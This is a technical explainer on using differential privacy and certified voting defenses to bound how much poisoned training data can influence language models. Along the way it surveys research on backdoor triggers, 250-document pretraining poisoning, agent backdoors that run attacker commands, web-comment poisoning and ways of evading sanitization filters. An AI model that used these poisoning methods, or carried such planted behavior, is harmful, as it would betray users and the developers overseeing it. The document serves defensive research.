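# Differential privacy and certified poisoning defenses as provable limits on training influence

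## Data poisoning, backdoors and what a certificate promises

Differential privacy and certified poisoning defenses are two families of methods for training machine-learning models. Both come with a mathematical proof that changing a limited number of training examples cannot change the model, or one of its outputs, by more than a stated amount. Computer scientists devised differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database, while certified poisoning defenses came from computer security. Both matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text written by strangers, some of whom may want to change what the model does.

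Training is a procedure A that takes a dataset D and returns a model A(D). For a language model, the dataset is a huge collection of documents, and the model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input text. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them batch by batch to make the model better at predicting the documents. Training influence is the difference between A(D) and A(D′), where D′ is the same dataset with some part changed. Ordinary training puts no useful limit on that difference. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single bad data point can in some cases move an undefended model arbitrarily far.

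### Poisoning, backdoors and corrupted values

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. Spam filters are an old target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary business mail, and after training on it, the filter starts to rate ordinary business mail as spam. The victim will probably notice fairly soon, because the filter now fails on everyday messages.

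A backdoor is harder to notice because it is unwanted behavior, learned in training, that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. The lecture notes *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy* (Mądry, Amini and colleagues, 2018) give a small example with images of handwritten digits. The attacker picks 100 training images at random, draws a small pattern in the corner of each and relabels them all as "0". In these images, the shape of the digit no longer explains the label, so the model learns to rely on the pattern. It then classifies 90% of test images with the pattern as "0". It still performs well on unmarked images, so it passes the usual accuracy check.

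Language models can also have backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Some refuse a harmful request but answer it if "pls" follows. Other triggers include the phrase "the year is 2027", a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and a mention of a particular famous person. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with only 250 documents.

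Value corruption is a change in what a model generally aims at or favors. It is broader than a backdoor, which ties one fixed response to one trigger. For example, an assistant that has learned to side with a certain politician might slant its news summaries, be slow to mention evidence against the politician, and rank the politician's allies slightly higher when it screens job applicants. No particular phrase triggers this, and each answer looks defensible on its own. Hughes and colleagues give an auditor checking a model for "secret loyalties" as one motivation for their work. The closest models in their collection write negative text about one named person whenever that person comes up, which is still one response to one topic.

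### What a test can establish and what a certificate can

A defense's success against known poisoning attacks does not show that it will stop the next one, because the range of possible attacks is practically unlimited. Steinhardt and colleagues made this argument in 2017, and the same three researchers demonstrated the problem a year later.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters that remove suspicious-looking points before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, so a developer running the standard tests would have thought the filters worked. They then designed three new attacks to evade them. One technique was to place poisoned points close together, so that a filter that discards points far from their nearest neighbors would keep them. Another was to treat each filter's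 rule as a constraint and search for the most damaging points that satisfy it. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

Those were simple classifiers, and detection has advanced since then. But it isn't obvious that defenders of language models are better off in 2026. Hughes and colleagues gave the defender full access to the model's parameters and knowledge of the bad behavior to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three search methods that follow the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A much cruder method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. It tried about 24,000 candidate tokens (words or fragments of words) and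 ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. But the experimenters had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real auditor can't be sure that the trigger is on the list, especially if it is a long phrase or a style of writing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated outcome. It covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, and normally holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the defense. It gives no information about attacks beyond the limit. A defense certified for up to ten altered documents could fail completely at eleven or hold up against a thousand.

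In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who discards training points that lie too far from the center of their class and trains on the rest. They computed a certificate, an upper limit on the error that any attacker could cause by adding a given share of poisoned points. They call the limit approximate because it relies on two assumptions: the dataset must be large enough for training error and test error to stay close, and removing outliers must not much change what a model learns from the clean data. On the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, the certified limit was 7% error with 30% poisoned data, and no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%.

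That ceiling is correct, but it applies only to an idealized filter that already knows the true center of each class. A real filter has to estimate the centers from the data, including the poison. With the same 30% of poisoned data, an attacker could shift those estimates and raise the error to 40%.

A second limit, which matters more for backdoors, is that the certificate covered only the average error over ordinary test inputs. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase barely changes that average, so a model could satisfy such a certificate and still have the backdoor.

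### Noise and votes

Two recipes account for most of the proofs that apply here, and arithmetic is enough to see why both work.

The first is to clip and add noise. Suppose 100 people rate a film from 0 to 10 and a website publishes the average. If the site accepts whatever people type, one person entering 1,000,000 moves the average by about 10,000. So the site clips the ratings, turning anything above 10 into 10 and anything below 0 into 0. Changing one entry then moves the average by at most 10/100, or 0.1. Before publishing, the site also adds a random number, typically a few tenths in size. If it draws that number from a Laplace distribution of scale 0.2 (a sharply peaked curve that falls away exponentially on both sides), shifting the average by 0.1 multiplies the probability of any published result by at most e^(0.1/0.2) = e^0.5, about 1.65. The exponent, 0.5 here, is called ε.

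Suppose that if every rating were honest, the published average would exceed 8 with probability 1%. One liar can raise that probability to at most 1.65%. Each additional liar can multiply it by the same factor, so three liars can raise it to at most about 4.5%. For ten liars the bound is 148%, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Differentially private training applies the same treatment to the change that each training example makes to the parameters.

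The second method is to split the training data and take a vote. For example, five models each learn to sort email from a separate fifth of the messages, and the majority label wins. Inserting or deleting one message affects at most one model. If all five models label a new email "spam", an attacker must change three votes to change the result, so the result is safe against any two insertions or deletions. A four-to-one vote is safe against one, and a three-to-two vote has no guarantee. The rule that assigns messages to models must depend only on each message's own content. Otherwise, one insertion could reassign other messages and affect all five models.

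Adding noise limits how much an attacker can shift the probability of any outcome, and this limit weakens as the attacker changes more examples. The vote guarantees the prediction for one particular input, with no probability involved, but only up to a number of changes that can be calculated from the vote count. Both methods reduce accuracy, because the noise typically puts the published average off by 0.2 and each of the five models learns from only a fifth of the data.

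### Where the ideas came from

In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) considered a trusted server that answers questions about a confidential database and adds random noise to each true answer. They wanted someone who sees the answer to learn next to nothing about any individual. They proved that the right amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, roughly the most that any one record can change the answer (the 0.1 in the film example). The same inequality also limits poisoning, because if one record hardly affects the output, a person who controls one record has little influence over the output.

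Jeffrey Wu's post *Differential privacy and data poisoning* (2017) proposed using the definition in that second way. Its running example is a Netflix dataset in which 500,000 users gave 20,000 films about 100 million ratings, an average of 5,000 per film. If 1% of the users are malicious, those 5,000 people are enough to cancel the honest signal for a typical film. Wu did not think privacy techniques could do much about that, but thought these techniques could blunt a cheaper attack, in which a single user gives bad ratings to every film but one. Wu conceded that weakening the assumed attacker to get a guarantee goes against normal security practice, but argued that fake accounts cost money and that existing systems probably had essentially no guarantees anyway.

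The post acknowledges weaknesses that still apply. Under pure differential privacy, a group of g users can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(gε), and the attacker chooses g, so we can't assume that gε is small. Practical versions also have a small additive allowance, δ, and when both ε and δ are above zero, the guarantee for large groups is even weaker. If ε were exactly zero, the damage would grow only in proportion to the group's size, but useful algorithms rarely achieve that. Wu hoped that the proof would cover small groups of attackers and that other methods, such as looking at patterns of account creation, would catch large ones.

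Two years later, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) turned the argument into theorems in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They score an attack by how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and show that changing k training examples can shrink the expected score by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24 changed examples. Their own attacks on differentially private learners succeeded once they could poison enough examples, though less well than the theorem permits. They read this gap as a hint that the protection is stronger than the proof shows. That may be true, but a better attack might also close the gap.

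The vote also has roots in privacy research. Mądry and colleagues describe PATE, a scheme that splits sensitive data among several "teacher" models and uses their majority label, which does not depend on any single teacher when the consensus is strong. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) turned splitting and voting into a defense against poisoning that certifies each test input separately. They distinguish this from the 2017 guarantee about average accuracy.

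### One proved step in a safety case

Wu relies on a theorem for small attacks and ordinary vigilance for the rest. Engineers in dangerous industries already argue in a similar way when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to advanced AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a "north star" that the company has not yet reached.

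Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe. A developer may still be able to prove one link in the argument. Take the claim that outsiders have not planted a backdoor that makes the model leak passwords. The argument might run as follows:

1. Outsiders placed at most k documents in the training data. (The evidence is records of where the data came from.)
2. Changing k documents can raise the probability of a password leak by no more than a stated amount. (This is the theorem.)
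3. Training on untampered data gives a model that almost never leaks passwords. (The evidence is experiments.)
4. The code that ran is the procedure in the theorem. (The evidence is a code review.)

The theorem rules out triggers that nobody knows about, which tests are worst at ruling out. The other three steps are as fallible as before. If outsiders actually placed ten times k documents, step 2 is still true but no longer helps.

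Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI lean too heavily on the developer's failure to find problems in the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the safety case. A limit on training influence addresses that complaint fairly well, since it is a property of the training procedure that the developer has to build in before training starts. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what everyone hoped. A theorem doesn't prevent this, because a vacuous bound looks as rigorous as a useful one, and readers can only tell them apart by putting in the numbers.

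## Stating the claim: what is counted, how many changes, and which outcome

Before putting in the numbers, a developer has to decide what they count. "Poisoned data has little influence on this model" is too vague for anyone to check. A checkable version, with invented figures, might read:

> Suppose outsiders add at most 250 documents, each no longer than 2,000 tokens, to the pretraining data and change nothing else. Then training has at most a 2% chance of producing a model that runs unrequested commands in more than one response in 1,000.

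Let d(D, D′) be the number of units in which datasets D and D′ differ. The claim is that some outcome holds for A(D′) whenever d(D, D′) ≤ k, where k is the poisoning budget, the largest number of units that the developer assumes an attacker can change. A careless choice of unit, budget or outcome can produce a correct proof that does not cover a real attack.

### What counts as one change

The unit of protection is whatever counts as one change. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *event-level privacy* using a small unit, one event, such as a single transaction or row. For a language model, a comparable unit is one training sequence, the fixed-length block of text that the model processes at a time. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens. A larger unit could be a whole document, everything by one contributor, or everything from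 one source, such as a website.

Small units are easier to protect, but a guarantee for one document is much weaker against someone who writes 250 of them. Counting documents also ignores their length. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, points out that an attacker who could guarantee one page a place in the training data could make that page longer. A document budget therefore needs a length cap, with longer documents counting as several.

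Counting malicious websites also fails when an attacker posts poison on honest ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) studies this attack in website comment sections. One person can comment on thousands of sites, so a limit of "at most ten malicious websites" doesn't cover the attack. Counting contributors would, but only if the developer knows who wrote each paragraph, and for crawled web text the developer usually can't find out.

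The budget also has to include every document the attacker touched, even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught language models a secret that never appears in the training text, using less than 0.005% of the tokens.

### Adding, removing and replacing

Proofs for voting defenses usually count insertions and removals. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) defines the distance between two training sets as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one into the other. Editing a document counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one. A guarantee with k = 250 therefore covers 125 edited encyclopedia articles, not 250.

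Some certificates have much larger budgets because they cover only a narrower kind of change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against up to nine arbitrary insertions or deletions. A variant of their method certified at least half against more than 300 changes, but only if the attacker changes labels and not images. Web text has no separate labels, so nine is the relevant comparison for pretraining.

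### The training stage and the attacker's other powers

Developers pretrain a language model on web text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected and can create a false sense of security. Their warning is about privacy, but it also applies to poisoning. A guarantee for either pretraining or fine-tuning gives no protection against poisoned data in the other, so a claim about the finished model needs a budget for each stage.

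The procedure A also has to include whatever the developer does to the data beforehand. If a filter learns from the corpus which pages to keep, one poisoned page could affect whether many clean pages are kept.

Attackers may control more than documents. Someone who plants a backdoor normally plans to put the trigger into a prompt later. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* extends the voting guarantee to backdoors, but only by assuming that the trigger would not have caused an unpoisoned model to make a mistake. An attacker might also talk to an early version of the model and write new training data in response, which a proof about a fixed dataset doesn't automatically cover. All these proofs also assume an honest developer. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who trains a backdoored agent and then gives it away.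 A document budget doesn't describe that attacker, or an insider who can alter the training code.

### Which outcome the proof limits

A voting certificate covers one output. Checking many prompts gives a rate, such as "for 80% of test prompts, no attack within the budget changes the answer". This rate, like the 2017 certificate for average error, gives little information about prompts that contain a secret trigger.

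Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can raise the probability that training produces a model with a given bad property. This can be any property of the whole model, even "some short phrase makes this model leak passwords". But evidence about how likely clean training is to produce a model with that property is hard to get, because nobody can test for it directly.

A stated probability can also be ambiguous. A 1% chance of a leak could mean that every model leaks in 1% of its responses, or that one training run in 100 produces a model that always leaks. These are very different risks for a developer who trains once and serves the result to millions of people. Training runs can differ widely by chance. When Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one poisoned fine-tuning run with four random seeds, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

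### How many documents an attack needs

Strictly speaking, k should reflect how many documents outsiders could have placed, but the number an attack needs is a useful benchmark. If researchers have already carried out an attack with 250 documents, a developer with a certificate for ten has to show by other means that nobody placed 250.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for several kinds of attack, and 0.001% for simple ones such as making the model unusable when a trigger appears. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which would be a lot of work for an attacker.

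Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 pretraining runs. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50.

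The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used a backdoor that switches the answer to German. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, made a bigger difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

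Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviors, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated ones need more documents. Their language-switching backdoors also faded, at varying speeds, when training continued on clean data. In simulated safety training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the GPT-3.5 backdoor, and similar training almost erased one from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which targeted the planted behavior directly, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't target it this way.

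Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The models used the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. All later training was clean. The planted behavior was to run an attacker's program on the user's machine whenever the trigger appeared.

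The main measure, Pass@32, counts a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the malicious command. The rationale is that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.7%, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. Accuracy on clean tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

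The largest agent produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single responses. If every prompt had that chance on each try, 32 tries would almost always produce the command at least once, so the backdoor must fire much more often on some prompts than on others. A claim should also specify whether it covers single responses or sets of 32, because a proof that limits the command to 1% of responses still allows up to a 32% chance that it appears at least once in 32 responses.

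The effect of a 0.1% poisoning budget depended heavily on the attack. Pass@32 fell to 10.5% with a rare string as the trigger, and was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger but a different style of poisoned document. Results like these can show that a given budget is enough for an attacker, but not that a smaller one is safe.

Smaller doses had much less effect. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave a Pass@32 of 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter agent and 2,500 documents gave 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the smaller dose to noise. With 250 documents, the malicious command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs. So 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish but, on this evidence, not to hijack an agent. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found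 that their tool-use backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. As in the simpler attacks, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

The largest commercial models may not be equally hard to hijack. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, success rose with model size, and the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend for a milder goal, making a model favor one company over a rival. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining but by only 2.6 after clean fine-tuning, while the smallest model kept a much larger share of the effect.

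### How many documents an attacker can place

Graf and colleagues also provide one of the few estimates of how much poisoned text an attacker could get into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 180,000 crawled web pages. They then simulated adding poisoned comments to those pages and processing them as a developer would. The comment survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

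At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. A million attempts would place about 1,300. Most failures occur because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if all the sites accepted them.

These figures may exaggerate the danger. Many sites block automated posting, and Graf and colleagues didn't test that on live sites. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The filters came from a single open dataset, and another developer's filters might let through more or less. Even so, for a model trained on the open web, k = 250 looks like the minimum a developer should aim for rather than a cautious upper limit. Removing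 comments before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest, would justify a small k better than any argument about attackers' patience.

### From documents to sequences

Suppose the budget is 250 documents but the theorem counts sequences of 1,024 tokens. The poisoned documents in Souly et al. averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by 1,024 gives 410.2, so they occupy at least 411 sequences.

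That minimum assumes the poisoned documents are placed end to end. A simple way to prepare the data is to join all documents into one stream and cut the stream into sequences of 1,024 tokens. A document of L tokens at a random place in the stream then overlaps 1 + (L − 1)/1,024 sequences on average. A 1,680-token document overlaps an average of 2.64 sequences, so 250 scattered documents overlap about 660.

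Repetition raises the number further, because developers often train a model on some sources more than once. In the data for *VaultGemma*, a document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. With seven copies of each, the poisoned documents would appear in about 4,600 sequences.

The developer can compare the real model with one trained on the same sequences, but with the 660 that contain poison blanked out, so that the remaining text is clean. The VaultGemma guarantee covers this comparison because it uses a rule called "zeroing-out", under which two datasets are neighbors if one has a blank where the other has a sequence. Comparing with the stream as it was before the poison was inserted would involve too many changes for the guarantee to be useful, because inserting a document shifts every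 later cut and so changes nearly all the sequences after it. The developer's evidence about clean training then has to apply to the slightly smaller dataset left after blanking, which seems a safe assumption.

The table applies the same calculation to three attacks. Hu and colleagues used documents only about 200 tokens long, so their 2,500 documents contain little more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. But scattered short documents appear in many more sequences.

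| Unit | Gibberish backdoor, 250 documents | Agent backdoor, low dose (Pass@32 of 1.4%) | Agent backdoor, 0.1% of tokens (Pass@32 up to 92.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Sources (websites) | 1 to 250 | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to about 500,000 |
| Documents | 250 | 2,500 | about 500,000 |
| Tokens | 420,000 | about 500,000 | about 100 million |
| 1,024-token sequences, minimum | 411 | about 490 | about 98,000 |
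| Sequences, documents scattered at random | about 660 | about 3,000 | about 600,000 |
| Sequences, scattered and repeated seven times | about 4,600 | about 21,000 | about 4.2 million |

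## Limiting influence with noise: differentially private training

Whichever unit the developer counts, differential privacy starts from a change to just one of them. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and every set S of possible models,

P(A(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities come from the random numbers that training uses. The limit is the same as in the film example, except that a trained model replaces the published average and δ is added. To apply it to poisoning, let D be the clean data, D′ the same data with one poisoned unit, and S the set of all models with a particular backdoor.

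The inequality holds for every set S, so the developer doesn't have to list the bad models or be able to recognize one. It holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the code and the amount of noise, as long as the attacker doesn't know the random numbers. It also holds with D and D′ swapped, so one poisoned unit can't do much to lower the chance that the model has a good property, such as refusing to write malware.

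The δ term allows for outcomes that the factor e^ε doesn't cover, and the definition doesn't limit how bad those outcomes are. For example, a procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶ even if it gives the attacker exactly the desired model in one run in a million, as long as the poison has no effect in all the others. So δ has to be far smaller than the probability the developer hopes to guarantee.

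### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to satisfy the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. VaultGemma's developers used it. For each example in a batch, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how changing that parameter would affect the model's error on the example. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the private version as

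new parameters = old parameters − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise),

where η is the learning rate. One step goes as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute each example's gradient, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C without changing its direction.
3. Add up the results.
4. Add a random number to each entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
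5. Multiply by η and subtract from the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and C and σ are both 1. The batch has two honest examples, with gradients (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), and a poisoned one with gradient (−30, 40). The honest gradients have lengths 0.5 and 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Without clipping, the sum would be (−29.1, 41.2), almost entirely because of the poisoned example. Clipping shrinks the poisoned gradient from length 50 to length 1, or (−0.6, 0.8), and the sum becomes (0.3, 2.0). The sum would have been (0.9, 1.2) without the poisoned example, so the attacker has moved it by a distance of exactly 1. If the noise is (0.5, −1.1), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.9), and with η = 0.1 the parameters change by (−0.08, −0.09).

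No single example can move the sum by more than C, whatever it contains, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to distinguish from random variation. In a batch of three, the noise also hides the effect of the clean examples, so developers use very large batches. If 10,000 clean examples each push a parameter by 0.3 in the same direction, they contribute 3,000 to the sum, while the noise is still about 1.

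The clipping step also determines the unit of protection. If the developer clips the gradient of each training sequence, the guarantee applies to individual sequences. To limit a whole contributor's influence, the developer has to compute one gradient from everything that contributor wrote and clip it.

### Thousands of steps

A poisoned example is absent from most batches, which weakens the attacker. If a step that includes the example can multiply the probability of some outcome by at most e, about 2.72 (ignoring δ), and the example has a 1% chance of being in the batch, the factor for the step is at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.72, or about 1.017. Researchers call this amplification by subsampling. It depends on the developer choosing batches at random in the way the proof assumes. Many training systems instead use batches of a fixed size, where a poisoned example replaces a clean one and can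 move the sum by 2C. Ganesh finds that such a system needs about twice the noise for nearly the same ε.

Training repeats the step many times, and the losses accumulate. The simplest rule, called basic composition, adds up the ε of each step. A factor of 1.017 per step corresponds to an ε of 0.017, so 2,000 steps would give an ε of 34, a useless guarantee. This rule is too pessimistic because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. Some steps' outcomes are more probable with the poison and others are more probable without it, so they partly cancel out. Programs called privacy accountants track the whole distribution of these gains and losses. For plain Gaussian noise, 2,000 steps have the same effect as one step in which the poison shifts the sum √2,000, or about 45, times as far.

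The guarantee still holds after anything the developer does to the model without going back to the training data. This property is called post-processing. It follows from the definition, which applies to every set S of models, including "models that leak passwords after clean fine-tuning". If the developer trains five models and keeps the one that does best, the guarantee holds for that model only if it covers all five runs together.

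### Several poisoned units

The guarantee for k units follows from changing them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of a bad model after clean training and pₖ the probability after k changes. One change gives p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₀ + δ. Applying the inequality again gives p₂ ≤ e^(2ε)·p₀ + e^ε·δ + δ. After k changes, the δ terms form a geometric series, and the result is

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

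This is group privacy. Some papers use a simpler and looser added term, k·e^(kε)·δ. The table uses the sharper formula with δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Units changed (k) | Factor, ε = 0.1 | Added term, ε = 0.1 | Factor, ε = 1 | Added term, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 22,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 490 million | 0.28 |
| 50 | 148 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10²¹ | above 1 |
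| 100 | 22,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁴³ | above 1 |
| 250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | above 1 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | above 1 |

Once the added term exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous for every outcome, however unlikely, which happens at 22 units for ε = 1 and 185 units for ε = 0.1.

The formula uses only ε and δ, so it must cover the worst procedure that satisfies them, and DP-SGD is better than that. A developer can directly calculate the effect of k poisoned examples on DP-SGD. They move the sum by at most kC if they all land in one batch, but that rarely happens. With k = 100 and q = 1%, a batch contains one poisoned example on average, and 37% of batches contain none. Ganesh turns this into an exact calculation, using a technique from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023). Each step becomes Gaussian noise around a random shift, which depends on the number of poisoned examples in the batch.

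Ganesh compared the two methods on a run of 2,000 steps with q = 1%. In the exact calculation, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even when ε was as high as 50. With the generic conversion, it grew exponentially. With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a widely used software library that relied on the conversion returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the required values of δ were too small for its arithmetic. Even when ε grows only in proportion to k, the factor e^ε grows exponentially, and at ε = 50 it is about 5 × 10²¹. Exact accounting therefore extends the range of useful budgets but does not make large ones safe.

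Ganesh's calculation is exact only for an observer who sees the model after every step. For poisoning, usually only the final model matters, which could in principle help the defender a great deal. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* gives a small example with a linear loss function, where analyzing only the final model lowers ε from 0.806 to 0.291. For neural networks, Ganesh conjectures that the improvement is marginal and may be zero.

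### When clean training would almost never produce the backdoor

A developer may be able to tolerate a very large factor if clean training would almost never produce a particular backdoor. For example, if the probability under clean training is one in a trillion, multiplying it by 22,000 gives only about one in 45 million. This argument is an inference from the definition, not an established result about backdoors.

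The nearest published calculation, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through Data-Specific Indistinguishability* (Xiao, Yang and Suh, 2025), is about memorized secrets. They put a sentence with a random six-digit code into the fine-tuning data of GPT-2, a small language model. A model that has never seen the code has about a 0.13% chance of getting at least four of the six digits right. For a model trained with ε = 2 (under a guarantee related to differential privacy, explained below), the proof limits the chance to a little under 1%, and the measured rate was 0.2%. With five copies of the sentence in the data, the same formula gives a bound above 100%.

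The added term doesn't shrink with p₀, so it can limit how much a small p₀ improves the bound. By the group formula, the bound is at most e^(kε) · (p₀ + δ/(e^ε − 1)). Once p₀ is well below δ/(e^ε − 1), making the backdoor even less likely under clean training hardly improves the bound. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, δ/(e^ε − 1) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Part of this problem comes from summarizing the procedure with a single pair of numbers, ε and δ. One release with Gaussian noise satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ if each changed unit shifts the sum by at most 0.18 standard deviations of the noise. In that case, k changed units can raise p₀ to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + 0.18k), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For any fixed k, this bound approaches 0 as p₀ does.

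| Chance after clean training (p₀) | k = 10, group formula | k = 10, exact | k = 20, group formula | k = 20, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 100% | 30% | above 100% | 90% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0035% | 0.0013% | 77% | 0.8% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0013% | 0.000008% | 28% | 0.03% |

For a one-in-a-trillion event and 20 changed units, the exact bound is almost a thousand times lower than the group formula's. But the exact bound rises quickly, reaching 57% for the same event at 40 units.

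Justifying a tiny p₀ is harder, since nobody can train a trillion models to estimate it, but a counting argument sometimes works. Suppose the backdoor makes the model recommend a web address containing eight random letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such strings, and a model can recommend at most one of them in more than half of its responses to a given prompt. If the attacker chose the string at random, the chance that clean training would produce a model that recommends it that often is below one in a trillion.

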